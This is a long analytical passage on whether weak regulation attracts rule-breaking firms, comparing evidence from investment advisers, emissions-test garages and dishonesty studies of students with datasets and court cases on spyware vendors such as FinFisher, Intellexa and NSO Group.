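To isolate the effect of rules on firms' behaviour, researchers need a case in which the rules change for the same set of firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, provided one by moving mid-sized investment advisory firms, those managing roughly $25 million to $100 million, from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators. The firms had not asked to move, so bad firms picking a lenient regulator could not explain any immediate change in conduct.

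*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared these firms with others that stayed under the SEC. Complaints against the transferred firms rose by 30 to 40 per cent of the usual rate, relative to the comparison group. For example, if 10 in 1,000 advisers would normally have received a complaint, 13 or 14 did. The increase was larger where state regulators had fewer resources, which supports the view that weaker supervision caused it.

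A complaint is not proof of misconduct, and a new regulator may change how many complaints people make. Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of “Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct”* (2018), Reuter pointed out that federal and state regulators could differ both in how likely they were to catch real misconduct and in how often they recorded false alarms. A state office might pay more attention to local investors, for instance. Charoenwong and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how easy it was to file a complaint in each state. Their draft, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct* (2017), also reported that damages doubled and that firms or arbitrators denied a smaller share of complaints. If the transfer had merely encouraged more trivial complaints, one would expect the opposite. The draft put the rise in complaints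 at 60 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Firms with past complaints, a more distant regulator or more conflicts of interest reacted more strongly. Weak supervision therefore seems to have had the most effect on firms that were already more inclined to break rules. In a market that firms can choose to enter, this would make selection more harmful, because the firms most likely to enter would also be those whose conduct worsened most once they were in it.

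Charoenwong and colleagues also found a stronger reaction among firms that faced less competition. In vehicle testing, competition seems to have the opposite effect. Many American states require cars to pass an exhaust test, which the owner pays a private garage to carry out. The owner wants the car to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust take no part in the transaction. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

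This study has a huge sample, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the transfer of advisers. Garages choose where to open, and places with many garages may differ from places with few, for example in the cars people drive. A high pass rate can also mean that cars are clean. But a second study, Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, suggests that at least some garages manipulate results. It found a sudden drop in the number of results just at the legal limit. When a state tightened the limit but left the same garages to test their own customers' cars, more than half the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Repairs could hardly have improved so many cars so quickly.

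Competition probably works differently in the two trades because their customers want different things. An investor wants an honest adviser and may leave a dishonest one for someone better. A driver with a high-polluting car wants a lenient garage, and more garages make one easier to find. Neither the driver nor the garage has a reason to report the other, as with Shleifer's tax bribe. Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is worst where garages cannot easily compete on price. This fits the model by Dewatripont and Tirole, in which competition leaves ethical standards unchanged only if prices can adjust freely.

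### Opposite sorting in India and Denmark

Selection effects also need not run in the same direction everywhere. Economists have studied this by asking students to play dice games for money and comparing the results with the careers the students want. The students roll in private and report their own scores, so nobody can prove that any one of them lied, but an honest score is unlikely to be very high. Someone who rolls a die 40 times will score 140 on average and exceed about 165 only once in 100 attempts. If a third of a class reports scores that high, many of those students are lying.

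Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that students in India who cheated in a game were more likely to want a government job. More than a third of the students had scores in the top 1 per cent of what chance would predict, and apparent cheats were 6.3 per cent more likely to want government work, according to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds*. The study's most useful check was on real officials, whose cheating in the game predicted corrupt behaviour at work. Without that check, one could dismiss the results as students being playful over small sums.

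Hanna and Wang also tried other ways of identifying dishonest candidates. Students' attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict their job preferences, and neither did a game that was openly about corruption. Selecting candidates by ability would not have changed the average tendency to cheat. If firms are similar, a regulator will learn little about applicants' honesty by asking for their views on ethics or testing their technical competence.

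Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in Denmark in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*. They studied students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen, many of whom could choose between government and well-paid private work. The more honest students preferred public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and tended to prefer higher-paid private jobs.

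Both studies rely mainly on what students say they want, which may differ from the jobs they eventually take. India and Denmark also differ in many ways besides corruption, so comparing them cannot show that corruption causes the difference. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, by Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, makes that explanation more likely. It tested 1,091 people in ten countries and found that students hoping for public jobs were more dishonest in countries with more corruption. Corrupt governments may attract dishonest recruits, who may in turn keep those governments corrupt. There is less evidence that the workplace itself makes people honest: *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* reports randomised trials in five countries.

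The simplest explanation for the opposite results is that dishonest people go where dishonesty pays, as the entry condition implies. An Indian official may have chances to take bribes, while a Danish official has few and could earn more in a private firm. Weak regulation alone may therefore not attract rule-breakers. A country with no spyware law may attract none if it lacks skilled engineers, reliable banks or customers willing to pay for forbidden work, and a strict country with rich customers may keep many rule-breakers.

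### Firms that sell to governments

Of these studies, the broker research gives the strongest evidence of selection. People with worse records ended up under looser supervision, and more of them left when the stricter regulator acted. The transfer of investment advisers is the best evidence of a behaviour effect, because the firms did not choose it. No study here isolates a detection effect, but Honda's varying delays and the gaps in state insurance records show that it could easily distort measurements of the other effects. The effects cannot be ranked by size, because one study measures past records and another measures new complaints.

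Some spyware companies resemble the brokers who already had a second licence. The Intellexa and Cytrox businesses, for instance, had companies in four European countries. Such a group may be able to shift a contract from one country to another without moving its engineers. A company with a single office would find this much harder, so most vendors may not be able to switch regulators as easily as the American brokers did.

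The incentives in a spyware sale to an abusive customer are more like those in an exhaust test than those in financial advice. Investors eventually see losses in their accounts, and many complain, but people whose phones a government has hacked may never find out. The complaint records that made the adviser studies possible would therefore miss most of the harm from spyware.

Unlike with brokers or garages, the state that licenses a vendor in this trade may also be one of its customers, and may not want to lose a supplier that its own police or intelligence services use. The nearest parallel is in insurance, where Honigsberg and colleagues found that 7.5 per cent of the state legislators overseeing the industry were licensed to sell insurance. Olsen and colleagues' results raise the possibility that vendors selling to corrupt governments meet officials who are more willing than most to accept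 an illegal deal.

Finally, individual brokers keep the same registration number when they change employers, so researchers could connect an offence at one firm with a new job at another. But a spyware company can close, change its name or sell through a related company, so researchers comparing its conduct before and after a move must first work out which companies belong together.

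## Maps of the spyware industry

Researchers search company registers, court files, leaked emails and sales brochures, one country at a time, to work out how spyware companies are connected. The largest dataset of this kind is *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in September 2024. It covers 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Only 49 of them are spyware vendors. The others are 179 individuals, 95 investors, 36 subsidiaries, 32 holding companies, 24 business partners and 20 suppliers.

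In *Mythical Beasts*, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) extended the dataset to 561 entities in 46 countries. Only four of the 130 additions are vendors, and only 43 date from 2024. Many of the others had been operating for years before the researchers found them, so the 29 per cent increase in the dataset does not mean that the industry grew by that much in a year. The researchers also treated a company as active in 2024 if they found no evidence that it had closed, so the dataset may include some companies that had.

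Bromley and Maletta, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted 188 manufacturers of surveillance tools active in August 2025, in 31 states. The count covers seven kinds of tool, some of them routine, such as the interception systems that phone networks need to comply with official requests. Only 43 of the firms, in 18 states, make spyware. Bromley and Maletta counted a firm as making a tool if it advertised the tool or if two independent sources reported that it made one. They do not publish the list of firms, to avoid harming any they included by mistake, so nobody else can check it or look up the firms' legal records.

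The Carnegie Endowment's inventory covers buyers of spyware and of digital forensics tools, which extract data from phones that officials have already seized. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Of these governments, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 had bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. Three vendors, NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team, appear most often. Feldstein and Kot attribute this partly to the firms' large sales and partly to attention from journalists, who had a huge leak of Hacking Team's files to work with.

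These sources overlap. SIPRI's researchers used the Atlantic Council and Carnegie datasets to find companies, and the Atlantic Council's researchers used Carnegie's reports. If all three point to the same country, they may all be based on the same original reporting.

### Names, founders and countries

The Atlantic Council's researchers found several habits that one might expect of firms trying to escape rules, including changing names. In the 2024 edition, 7 of the 49 vendors (14.3 per cent) had changed their legal name, as had 11 of the 32 holding companies (34.4 per cent). The reported average of 1.4 name changes per entity can only describe entities that changed their names, since about nine in ten organisations in the dataset never did.

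The Israeli vendor Candiru changed its name four times without changing its corporate structure. A new name can keep a bank or a customer from finding old news stories, but it does not bring a new firm into the market. Renaming is therefore better evidence of a detection effect than of selection. The dataset also has no ordinary software companies for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 7 vendors in 49 is a lot.

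The evidence on founders is more directly relevant to selection because it concerns who stays in the market. Founders of vendors and suppliers in the dataset were involved in 2.2 companies on average. Former NSO Group employees started two other Israeli vendors, QuaDream and Interionet, and a former employee of the Indian company Appin registered the vendor BellTroX. If a government closes a vendor, the vendor's staff can evidently take their skills and contacts elsewhere.

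But people in other technology businesses also start several companies, as the Atlantic Council points out, and few people know how to break into a modern phone. The market selects for rule-breakers only if the founders who return are more willing than others to break rules. Egan and colleagues could test this for stockbrokers because their database recorded both jobs and misconduct. The six main trends in *Mythical Beasts* concern locations, careers, partnerships, names, corporate structures and investment, and none measures offences. A founder might have left a notorious vendor out of disgust at its conduct.

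Vendors also spread their companies across borders. Feldstein and Kot argue that vendors open offices in EU states known for weak enforcement of export controls. NSO Group set up subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, and Intellexa established itself in Cyprus, Greece and Malta. This looks like jurisdiction shopping, but a company might also want an EU office to be near customers there.

It is hard to tell whether a spyware company sells through a foreign intermediary to reach customers or to avoid export controls, even when the company has explained itself in court. In 2017 QuaDream began selling through a Cypriot company, InReach. According to the Atlantic Council's 2024 edition, QuaDream later told a court that InReach existed only to promote its products within the EU. In its 2026 work on intermediaries, the think tank describes the same arrangement as a way to bypass EU export controls.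 Both explanations could be true, but the court filing supports only the first.

### Brokers and resellers

A vendor can avoid some rules by selling through an intermediary, without opening an office anywhere. Intermediaries are brokers or resellers that operate between the maker of a tool and its final user. Brokers typically buy single components, such as a way to exploit a flaw in a phone's software, and sell them on. Resellers sell complete products, often under another name and with training and technical support.

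The 2024 edition of *Mythical Beasts* identified only two resellers. A year later, Graham and colleagues identified ten in Mexico alone. These companies had sold NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to Mexican government buyers, apparently using misleading contracts that hid the product and its maker. The resellers had been operating since at least 2011, and researchers learned of them from leaks, from documents that later Mexican governments released and by tracing well-connected individuals. The higher count therefore reflects better detection and is not evidence that the number of resellers grew.

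The Mexican contracts are the clearest evidence of deception in any of the three datasets. However, they do not show that NSO Group chose resellers that were more willing than others to break rules. They also do not establish that the ten resellers were rule-breaking firms in the strict sense, which would require proof that the contracts broke Mexican law.

For its 2026 brief on intermediaries, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project held group discussions and individual interviews in autumn 2025 with senior staff of hacking and vulnerability-research companies, security researchers, and people who had acted as intermediaries. All of them remain anonymous. Several industry participants said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit. At that rate, an exploit that passed through three brokers would cost 33 to 52 per cent more than the original seller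 charged.

In the entry model, this mark-up acts like a moving cost. A vendor whose engineers would be expensive to relocate can use an intermediary instead and pass the cost on to the buyer. The mark-up pays for introductions, training and support as well as secrecy. Participants said that vendors use intermediaries in third countries when they cannot or do not want to appear in a deal.

The brief also describes deals that would have been difficult without intermediaries. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it obtained Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Passitora, a company in the Intellexa group, through a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. The 2018 deal got around Bangladesh's own ban, so stricter licensing in the seller's country might not have stopped it.

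These cases fit a behaviour effect at least as well as a selection effect. An intermediary lowers *p* in the entry condition, the chance that the authorities will connect a sale to the vendor. A vendor may then make a forbidden sale that it would not have risked under its own name. Intermediaries can also weaken a vendor's control over its product. The chief executive of Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, said that a client had misused outdated versions of its spyware.

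Interviews can show how people arrange deals, what they charge and why a vendor might want a middleman, none of which appears in a company register. But they cannot measure what share of spyware goes through intermediaries or establish whether firms that use them break more rules. The intermediaries who took part had dealt with buyers in Europe and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and brokers who supply sanctioned governments are unlikely to volunteer for a think tank's discussion. The figure of 10 to 15 per cent comes from a group discussion, where participants may have influenced one another, so it is best treated as a plausible estimate by insiders.

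### Where the makers are

Most of the spyware makers on SIPRI's map are in countries with export controls, which is not what one might expect if weak rules attracted them. Israel has 11 of the 43 makers, Italy has 9 and India has 5. These three countries, which together have 58 per cent of the makers, all apply the Wassenaar control list. SIPRI also identified 43 states that have committed to using export controls against human rights abuses, either as EU members or by signing one of three international agreements. Of the 188 surveillance-tool makers, 68 per cent are in these states.

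The 68 per cent figure covers all seven kinds of tool, however. SIPRI's country table and lists of signatories make it possible to separate spyware from the rest:

| Makers | In states that apply the Wassenaar list | In states that have pledged to use export controls against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware (43) | 41 (95%) | 20 (47%) |
| Other surveillance tools only (145) | 137 (94%) | 108 (74%) |
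| All (188) | 178 (95%) | 128 (68%) |

Fewer than half of the spyware makers are in states that have made the pledge, compared with about three-quarters of the other firms, mainly because Israel and India have not made it. The timing does not suggest that spyware makers chose states outside the pledge, although that would produce such a gap. The three agreements date from 2023 to 2025, but NSO Group was already operating in Israel in 2010 and Candiru in 2014, so neither can have chosen Israel to avoid them. The gap may instead arise because governments with large spyware industries are reluctant to sign.

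Israel has other attractions for these firms. Several of its vendors have founders from the military, and one participant in the Atlantic Council's discussions said that researchers there can get funding to develop less obvious ways into a device. A country can have many spyware makers because many people there know how to make spyware.

The Wassenaar column is a weak test because it counts every mapped maker outside China. Russia and the United Arab Emirates also apply the Wassenaar list of controlled goods. A state can adopt the list and still approve nearly every sale or fail to check what its companies export. SIPRI's map is therefore evidence against the idea that spyware makers gather where there are no rules, but it provides little evidence on whether they gather where rules go unenforced.

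The SIPRI table also leaves out the places where jurisdiction shopping would be easiest to see. Bromley and Maletta assigned each firm to one state, normally that of its main production facilities, and deliberately ignored sales offices and subsidiaries. This suited their purpose of finding out where export rules would most likely apply. But their table lists no manufacturers in Bulgaria, Greece or Malta, where NSO Group or Intellexa set up companies. A vendor could keep its engineers in Israel, sign contracts in Cyprus and hold its shares in the British Virgin Islands, and SIPRI would count it once, in Israel.

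The Atlantic Council's dataset includes subsidiaries and holding companies, but its coverage depends on what each country's company register reveals. Graham and colleagues found that the registers of Britain and Czechia show a company's full history, including former names and officers, while those of Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands provide little or no information. They suggest these places probably appeal to firms that want to avoid scrutiny. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from their data, because the same secrecy would hide the firms that set up there.

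The two maps suggest that vendors make spyware where they can find skilled people, but are more flexible about where they sign contracts and register owners. If so, when a government tightens its rules, vendors may move their sales offices out of the country long before their development teams. The government could still inspect the developers, provided that its law covers their work for companies abroad.

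### American investors

The investment figures do not fit well with another way rule-breaking firms might come to dominate a market, in which respectable investors avoid it and vendors depend on owners who do not mind scandal. Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors in spyware, up from 11 in the previous edition, which made the United States the largest source of investors in their sample. The previous edition had listed 12, but they removed the defence company L3Harris because it did not meet their definition of an investor.

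Some of the money invested in spyware vendors comes from well-known firms. Battery Ventures, a large venture capital firm in Boston, invested in the Israeli vendor Paragon, as did the American firm AE Industrial Partners in late 2024. The Italian government later used Paragon's spyware against human rights defenders, according to Graham and colleagues. Another American firm, Francisco Partners, once owned NSO Group.

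These investors may think they are backing the lawful part of the trade. Paragon had worked to enter the American market, and an investor might expect a vendor with American customers to be more careful about whom it sells to. The investors may also have little to fear from a scandal, since share prices in Armour and colleagues' study did not fall when a firm's victims were outsiders.

The increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts investors, not dollars, and a single deal can involve several investors. It also doesn't show that the vendors' conduct changed. American owners could make a vendor more careful, since they have other businesses to protect, or their money could keep a badly behaved vendor operating. Researchers would need to compare each vendor's conduct before and after the investment to find out.

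In early 2025 another American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which had been on the Entity List since 2021. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, but the list does not in itself forbid buying a stake in a listed company. The investment therefore shows the limits of the rule and is not evidence that anyone broke it.

### The missing comparison group

A more basic problem with all this evidence is how the vendors were chosen. For the first edition of *Mythical Beasts*, Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024) started with a list of the "most visible" vendors, drawn mainly from reports by Amnesty International, Citizen Lab (a research group at the University of Toronto), the Carnegie Endowment and news organisations. They then searched registers and business databases for connected companies, and required at least two public sources for each entry. They acknowledge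 that the result consists mainly of firms found selling to governments that used spyware to abuse human rights. It could easily miss a vendor that sells to a few careful police forces and has never appeared in a leak or a scandal.

An invented example shows how a map based on journalists' work can mislead. Suppose that 50 of 100 vendors break rules and 50 do not. Ten firms in each group have moved to another country, so moving is unrelated to rule-breaking. Journalists expose 80 per cent of the rule-breakers but notice only 20 per cent of the others, so the map includes 40 rule-breakers and 10 other vendors. Rule-breakers would make up 80 per cent of the mapped vendors that had moved (8 of 10) and 80 per cent of those that had stayed (32 of 40). A reader who looked only at the vendors that had moved could wrongly conclude that moving is a habit of bad firms.

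In this example, comparing movers with stayers on the map gives the right answer. It would give the wrong answer if moving affected a firm's chance of exposure, for instance because a new subsidiary appears in a public register. Exposure can also cause the behaviour that researchers are trying to explain. For example, the Israeli vendor Equus changed its name after Google publicly identified it as a spyware maker in 2017. A dataset of exposed firms will therefore contain a larger share of firms with a reason to change their names than the industry as a whole.

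The maps probably miss some of the worst sellers too. *Mythical Beasts* includes only registered businesses with a public record. Feldstein and Kot describe a growing lower tier of small spyware firms, exploit brokers and hackers for hire, some of whom adapt free software from the internet. A hacker who sells spyware without forming a company would not appear. Legal action can also remove evidence. Reuters took down an investigation of Appin after a defamation suit, and Roberts and colleagues report that court orders have led to the removal of some of their other sources. Because the maps miss both good and bad firms, it is hard to say whether they make the industry look better or worse than it is.

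SIPRI's list depends less on scandal, because a company could qualify through its own advertising. If SIPRI shared the names confidentially, other researchers could check whether firms with subsidiaries in states with weak enforcement had worse earlier records than firms without them. Licensing authorities could supply an even better comparison group, since their files should include vendors that applied for permission and never caused a scandal. Israel has the most spyware makers, and its Defense Exports Control Agency may hold such records, but it does not publish them.

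## Histories of individual spyware vendors

Maps of the industry rarely record what a firm did before it entered a loosely regulated market, but histories of individual vendors sometimes do. For each of six well-known vendors, this section covers the firm's record before it entered the market or moved, whether it chose a country because of its rules, what rule a court or regulator found it had broken, and what happened next. All six are famous largely because of scandals, so their histories cannot show how common such conduct is.

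### FinFisher

FinFisher, a group of companies in Munich, sold state authorities a program called FinSpy that let them locate a phone's owner, record calls and chats, and copy the phone's data. Munich prosecutors say the group agreed in January 2015 to supply Turkey's National Intelligence Organisation for €5.04 million. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reports that the deal included training and support. EU states began to require licences for such exports the same year, and the prosecutors say FinFisher never had one.

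Prosecutors also accuse the company's executives of disguising the sale. According to an account carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, the executives passed the technology through a company they had set up in Bulgaria. The contract named that company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the customer. No such directorate existed, according to the prosecutors' statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2023). In the same statement, the prosecutors said that all the accused knew they needed a licence and that the Bulgarian authorities had not issued one either.

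FinFisher did not apply for a licence in Bulgaria, which makes jurisdiction shopping less likely. Bulgaria applies the same EU regulation as Germany, and a vendor looking for a lenient licensing office would have applied to the one in Sofia. If the prosecutors are right, FinFisher used Bulgaria as a disguise, to lower its chance of getting caught. Its reported transfer of work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement would be better evidence that loose regulation attracts rule-breaking firms, but the criminal charges concern its use of Bulgaria.

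FinFisher's earlier record offers little evidence on whether loosely regulated markets attract rule-breaking firms. In 2013 several campaign groups complained about the Gamma Group, which then included FinFisher, to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that has guidelines for multinational companies. The complaint alone does not show that the group broke those guidelines, and before 2015 there was no EU-wide licensing requirement that FinFisher could have broken.

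The Turkish sale might well have stayed secret if FinSpy had not appeared in the summer of 2017 on a website disguised as a campaign page for the Turkish opposition. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, a case history by the German legal group GFF, explains why this pointed to an offence. Technical analysis dated the program to after the licensing requirement began, and the German government confirmed in June 2019 that it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since then. GFF and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint the next month.

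Investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, according to ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin that joined the complaint. FinFisher did not answer reporters' questions about the searches. Prosecutors later seized the group's bank accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023, more than eight years after the contract, prosecutors charged four former executives. *Predatorgate*, written by the campaign network EDRi after the 2026 convictions of Intellexa's executives, notes that FinFisher's closure had not led to criminal convictions of its managers. Prosecutors thus closed the company down without a court ever finding that it broke the law.

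### Hacking Team

Hacking Team sold spyware from Italy under an Italian export licence, so it had no obvious need to look for weaker rules elsewhere. A leak exposed its internal files in 2015. EDRi describes Hacking Team, like FinFisher, as a vendor that campaigners effectively shut down without any executives being convicted. But the business survived under a new name, Memento Labs.

If Hacking Team's sales stayed within its licence, the people who approved them bear much of the responsibility for where the spyware went. The company's later history still shows that a vendor's product may stay on the market after the vendor closes.

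### Intellexa in Cyprus and Greece

Tal Dilian, a former commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, is the best example of a vendor choosing a country for its rules. He set up his first spyware business, Circles, in Cyprus in 2008, years before Intellexa existed. A vendor exporting from Israel needs a licence from the Defence Ministry, which considers whether the sale would harm Israel's security or international standing. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that operating from Cyprus let Dilian sell without seeking the Israeli regulator's approval. He could still fly home to recruit hackers as they left the intelligence services.

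Cyprus is bound by EU export rules as a member state, but its authorities seemed unwilling to enforce them. In 2023 an official told the Cypriot parliament that his ministry had never licensed a spyware export, then backtracked under questioning. A former presidential adviser has written that the head of Cypriot intelligence counted 29 Israeli-owned surveillance companies on the island in 2019. According to ICIJ, Cyprus reportedly received spyware tools from companies connected to Dilian in return for letting them operate.

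Dilian did not respond to ICIJ's questions, so this explanation of his choice is the journalists' own. Cyprus also had close ties with Israel and a large trade in company services, which may have attracted him too. More importantly, Circles was his first company in the business, so he had no commercial record to compare with those of Israeli founders who stayed at home. His choice is good evidence that weak enforcement attracts vendors, but weaker evidence that it attracts those more likely to break rules.

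Circles reportedly sold more than $100 million of products a year at its peak. In 2014, an American private equity firm bought it for a reported $130 million and merged it with NSO Group.

In 2019 a company Dilian owned installed new Wi-Fi equipment at Larnaca airport, along with three access points that took personal information from more than 9 million mobile devices. When this became known, he had to move his operations to Greece. The misconduct came before the move, as a selection effect predicts. However, Cyprus's weak enforcement had suited him for a decade, and he left because of the exposure, not because the government had tightened its export rules. Greece had the same EU regulation and was willing to license exports of Intellexa's Predator spyware, as it did for Madagascar.

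Sara Hamou, a lawyer who is Dilian's ex-wife and business partner, sat on the boards of more than 20 companies connected to him. The leaked records show that in 2019 an accountant told Hamou that Cypriot standards required her to disclose who owned one of Dilian's companies, and that otherwise the auditors would have to express a reservation in the accounts. One of her executives asked whether they could leave the information out. "Of course you can," the accountant replied. The finished audit contained neither the owner's name nor the reservation.

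In a separate leak, a lawyer for a French member of the Intellexa alliance described a way around export forms. The lawyer wrote that a company did not have to declare the final user if it combined surveillance equipment with other goods and sent it first to a third country. This was lawful avoidance if the lawyer had read the rules correctly, and potentially an offence if not. Companies can use a complicated corporate network either to avoid rules lawfully or to break them.

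Intellexa was based in a weakly regulated jurisdiction but also sought customers in more strictly regulated ones. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a German newspaper report that a former coordinator of Germany's secret services approached several German agencies on the company's behalf in 2021 and 2022. The domestic intelligence agency reportedly saw a presentation in July 2022.

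In *Markets Matter*, Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024) use Intellexa to argue that governments should pursue a vendor's investors and suppliers as well as the vendor. The US Treasury took a similar approach in 2024 when it sanctioned both people and companies in the group, the first such sanctions against a spyware vendor. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two other executives, but not on Dilian.

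The sanctions did not stop the use of Predator. Someone used it in May 2024 to hack the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido's phone, and Amnesty International found that Predator had also been used against a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in 2025. The customers in both cases could have bought it before the sanctions. But spyware needs a regular supply of new exploits to keep working on current phones, as Roberts and colleagues point out, so somebody was probably still maintaining Predator.

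### The Athens convictions

On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou, Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos over the use of Predator in Greece. Bitzios was a former Intellexa administrator, and Lavranos owned the security company that had allegedly bought the spyware. The court found the four guilty of breaching the confidentiality of telephone communications and illegally accessing information systems, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. The targets were 87 prominent people, including an opposition leader and the editor of the country's top newspaper.

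Amnesty International's *Greece* reports that Intellexa's founder and three others were each sentenced to 126 years and eight months. Under Greek law they would serve only eight years, as The Record's *Intellexa founder, three others sentenced to 8 years in prison* explains, and the court suspended the sentence until the appeals are over. All four remain free. In a November 2026 interview with the victims' lawyer, *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»*, the Greek news site Dnews still referred to them as convicted. The lawyer spoke of political pressure in their favour.

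These convictions are of individuals rather than Intellexa, and for hacking and privacy offences rather than illegal exports. They still come closer to proof than anything in the FinFisher case. They cannot help explain the move to Greece, because the spying took place in 2020 and 2021, after Dilian had left Cyprus. They would be useful evidence of selection if any of the four now entered the spyware trade in another country. Several executives linked to Intellexa have started businesses in Portugal, but the only one ICIJ identifies is Hamou's skincare company.

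Dilian told ICIJ that he would appeal and that the verdict was "fundamentally irreconcilable with the evidentiary record". He later maintained in a court document that he had sold Predator lawfully to Greek state authorities, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). The Greek government has consistently denied buying or using the spyware, and the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024. If Dilian is telling the truth, a government was the customer, and the case is more about how states use spyware than where vendors register. The trial court sent its record to prosecutors to investigate further offences, possibly including espionage.

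Journalists and campaigners reported in 2023 that Nexa Technologies, a French partner of Intellexa, had sold Predator to Egypt, Vietnam and Madagascar. Nexa, since renamed RB 42, told Panagiotopoulos that it had never designed or sold any spyware and had no ownership links with Intellexa.

Eight victims are also suing Intellexa's Athens company and people believed to be linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of the first known victims, has taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, as Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports.

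If the convictions survive the appeals, they may affect the defendants in other countries, unlike a refused licence. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told The Record that many countries could extradite them to Greece and that banks would avoid them. In the entry model, that would make the consequences of offending more severe in the loose country as well as the strict one, so offenders would gain less by moving.

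### NSO Group

NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware in Israel, has moved much less. When American investors bought the company in 2025, its spokesman said its headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel under the Defence Ministry's supervision, according to SC Media.

Natalia Krapiva of the campaign group Access Now says in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) that Israel controls exports of NSO's Pegasus spyware and has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, among others. Because NSO had official permission, these sales suggest that licensing was weak, not that NSO evaded it. Stricter conditions in Cyprus or Bulgaria would not have affected sales that Israeli officials had approved.

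NSO has claimed that it exports products from Cyprus, but the Cypriot government denied ever giving it a licence. ICIJ found a Cypriot company called Maravilhas, whose founders included an employee of NSO's parent company, Q Cyber Technologies. Maravilhas agreed to ship and install hardware for a Q Cyber subsidiary, and in November 2018 it billed that subsidiary for projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. ICIJ suggests that such an arrangement could explain the contradiction. But the invoices do not identify the hardware, and it may not have needed a licence.

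A US court found that NSO broke American law against hacking, which makes it a rule-breaking firm in the strict sense unless its appeal succeeds. In 2019, NSO's Pegasus spyware targeted about 1,400 users of WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta. WhatsApp sued, and a federal court in California ruled in its favour in late 2024. A jury then set the damages, but in October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive part from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The total is now $4.4 million, or about $3,100 for each person targeted. NSO appealed in November 2025, according to MLex's *NSO appeals $4.4 million verdict in spyware litigation brought by WhatsApp* (2025), and press freedom groups were still filing arguments with the appeals court in May 2026.

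Hamilton also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The ban will probably cost the company more than the $4.4 million in damages, because it rules out the most convenient way into a phone. NSO had warned her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to a report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, though the company had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

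To enforce the ban, WhatsApp has to prove that NSO breached it. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, after a Meta investigator found 23 new accounts with technical features that the company associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because that could help spyware makers avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Hamilton refused WhatsApp's request in October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence".

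Proving a spyware attack in public may reveal the methods used to detect it, making them less effective afterward. If so, a count of court findings will understate what the platforms' own investigators believe they have seen. The ruling does not establish that NSO broke the order, and the investigator may have been wrong.

It also matters who the victim is. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the same California district over Pegasus attacks on their phones. The court dismissed the case in September 2026, according to *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* by the Knight Institute, which represents the journalists and plans to appeal. The one large judgment against NSO went to a major technology company with its own investigators. The two lawsuits raised different legal questions, so their outcomes do not prove that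 courts favour companies.

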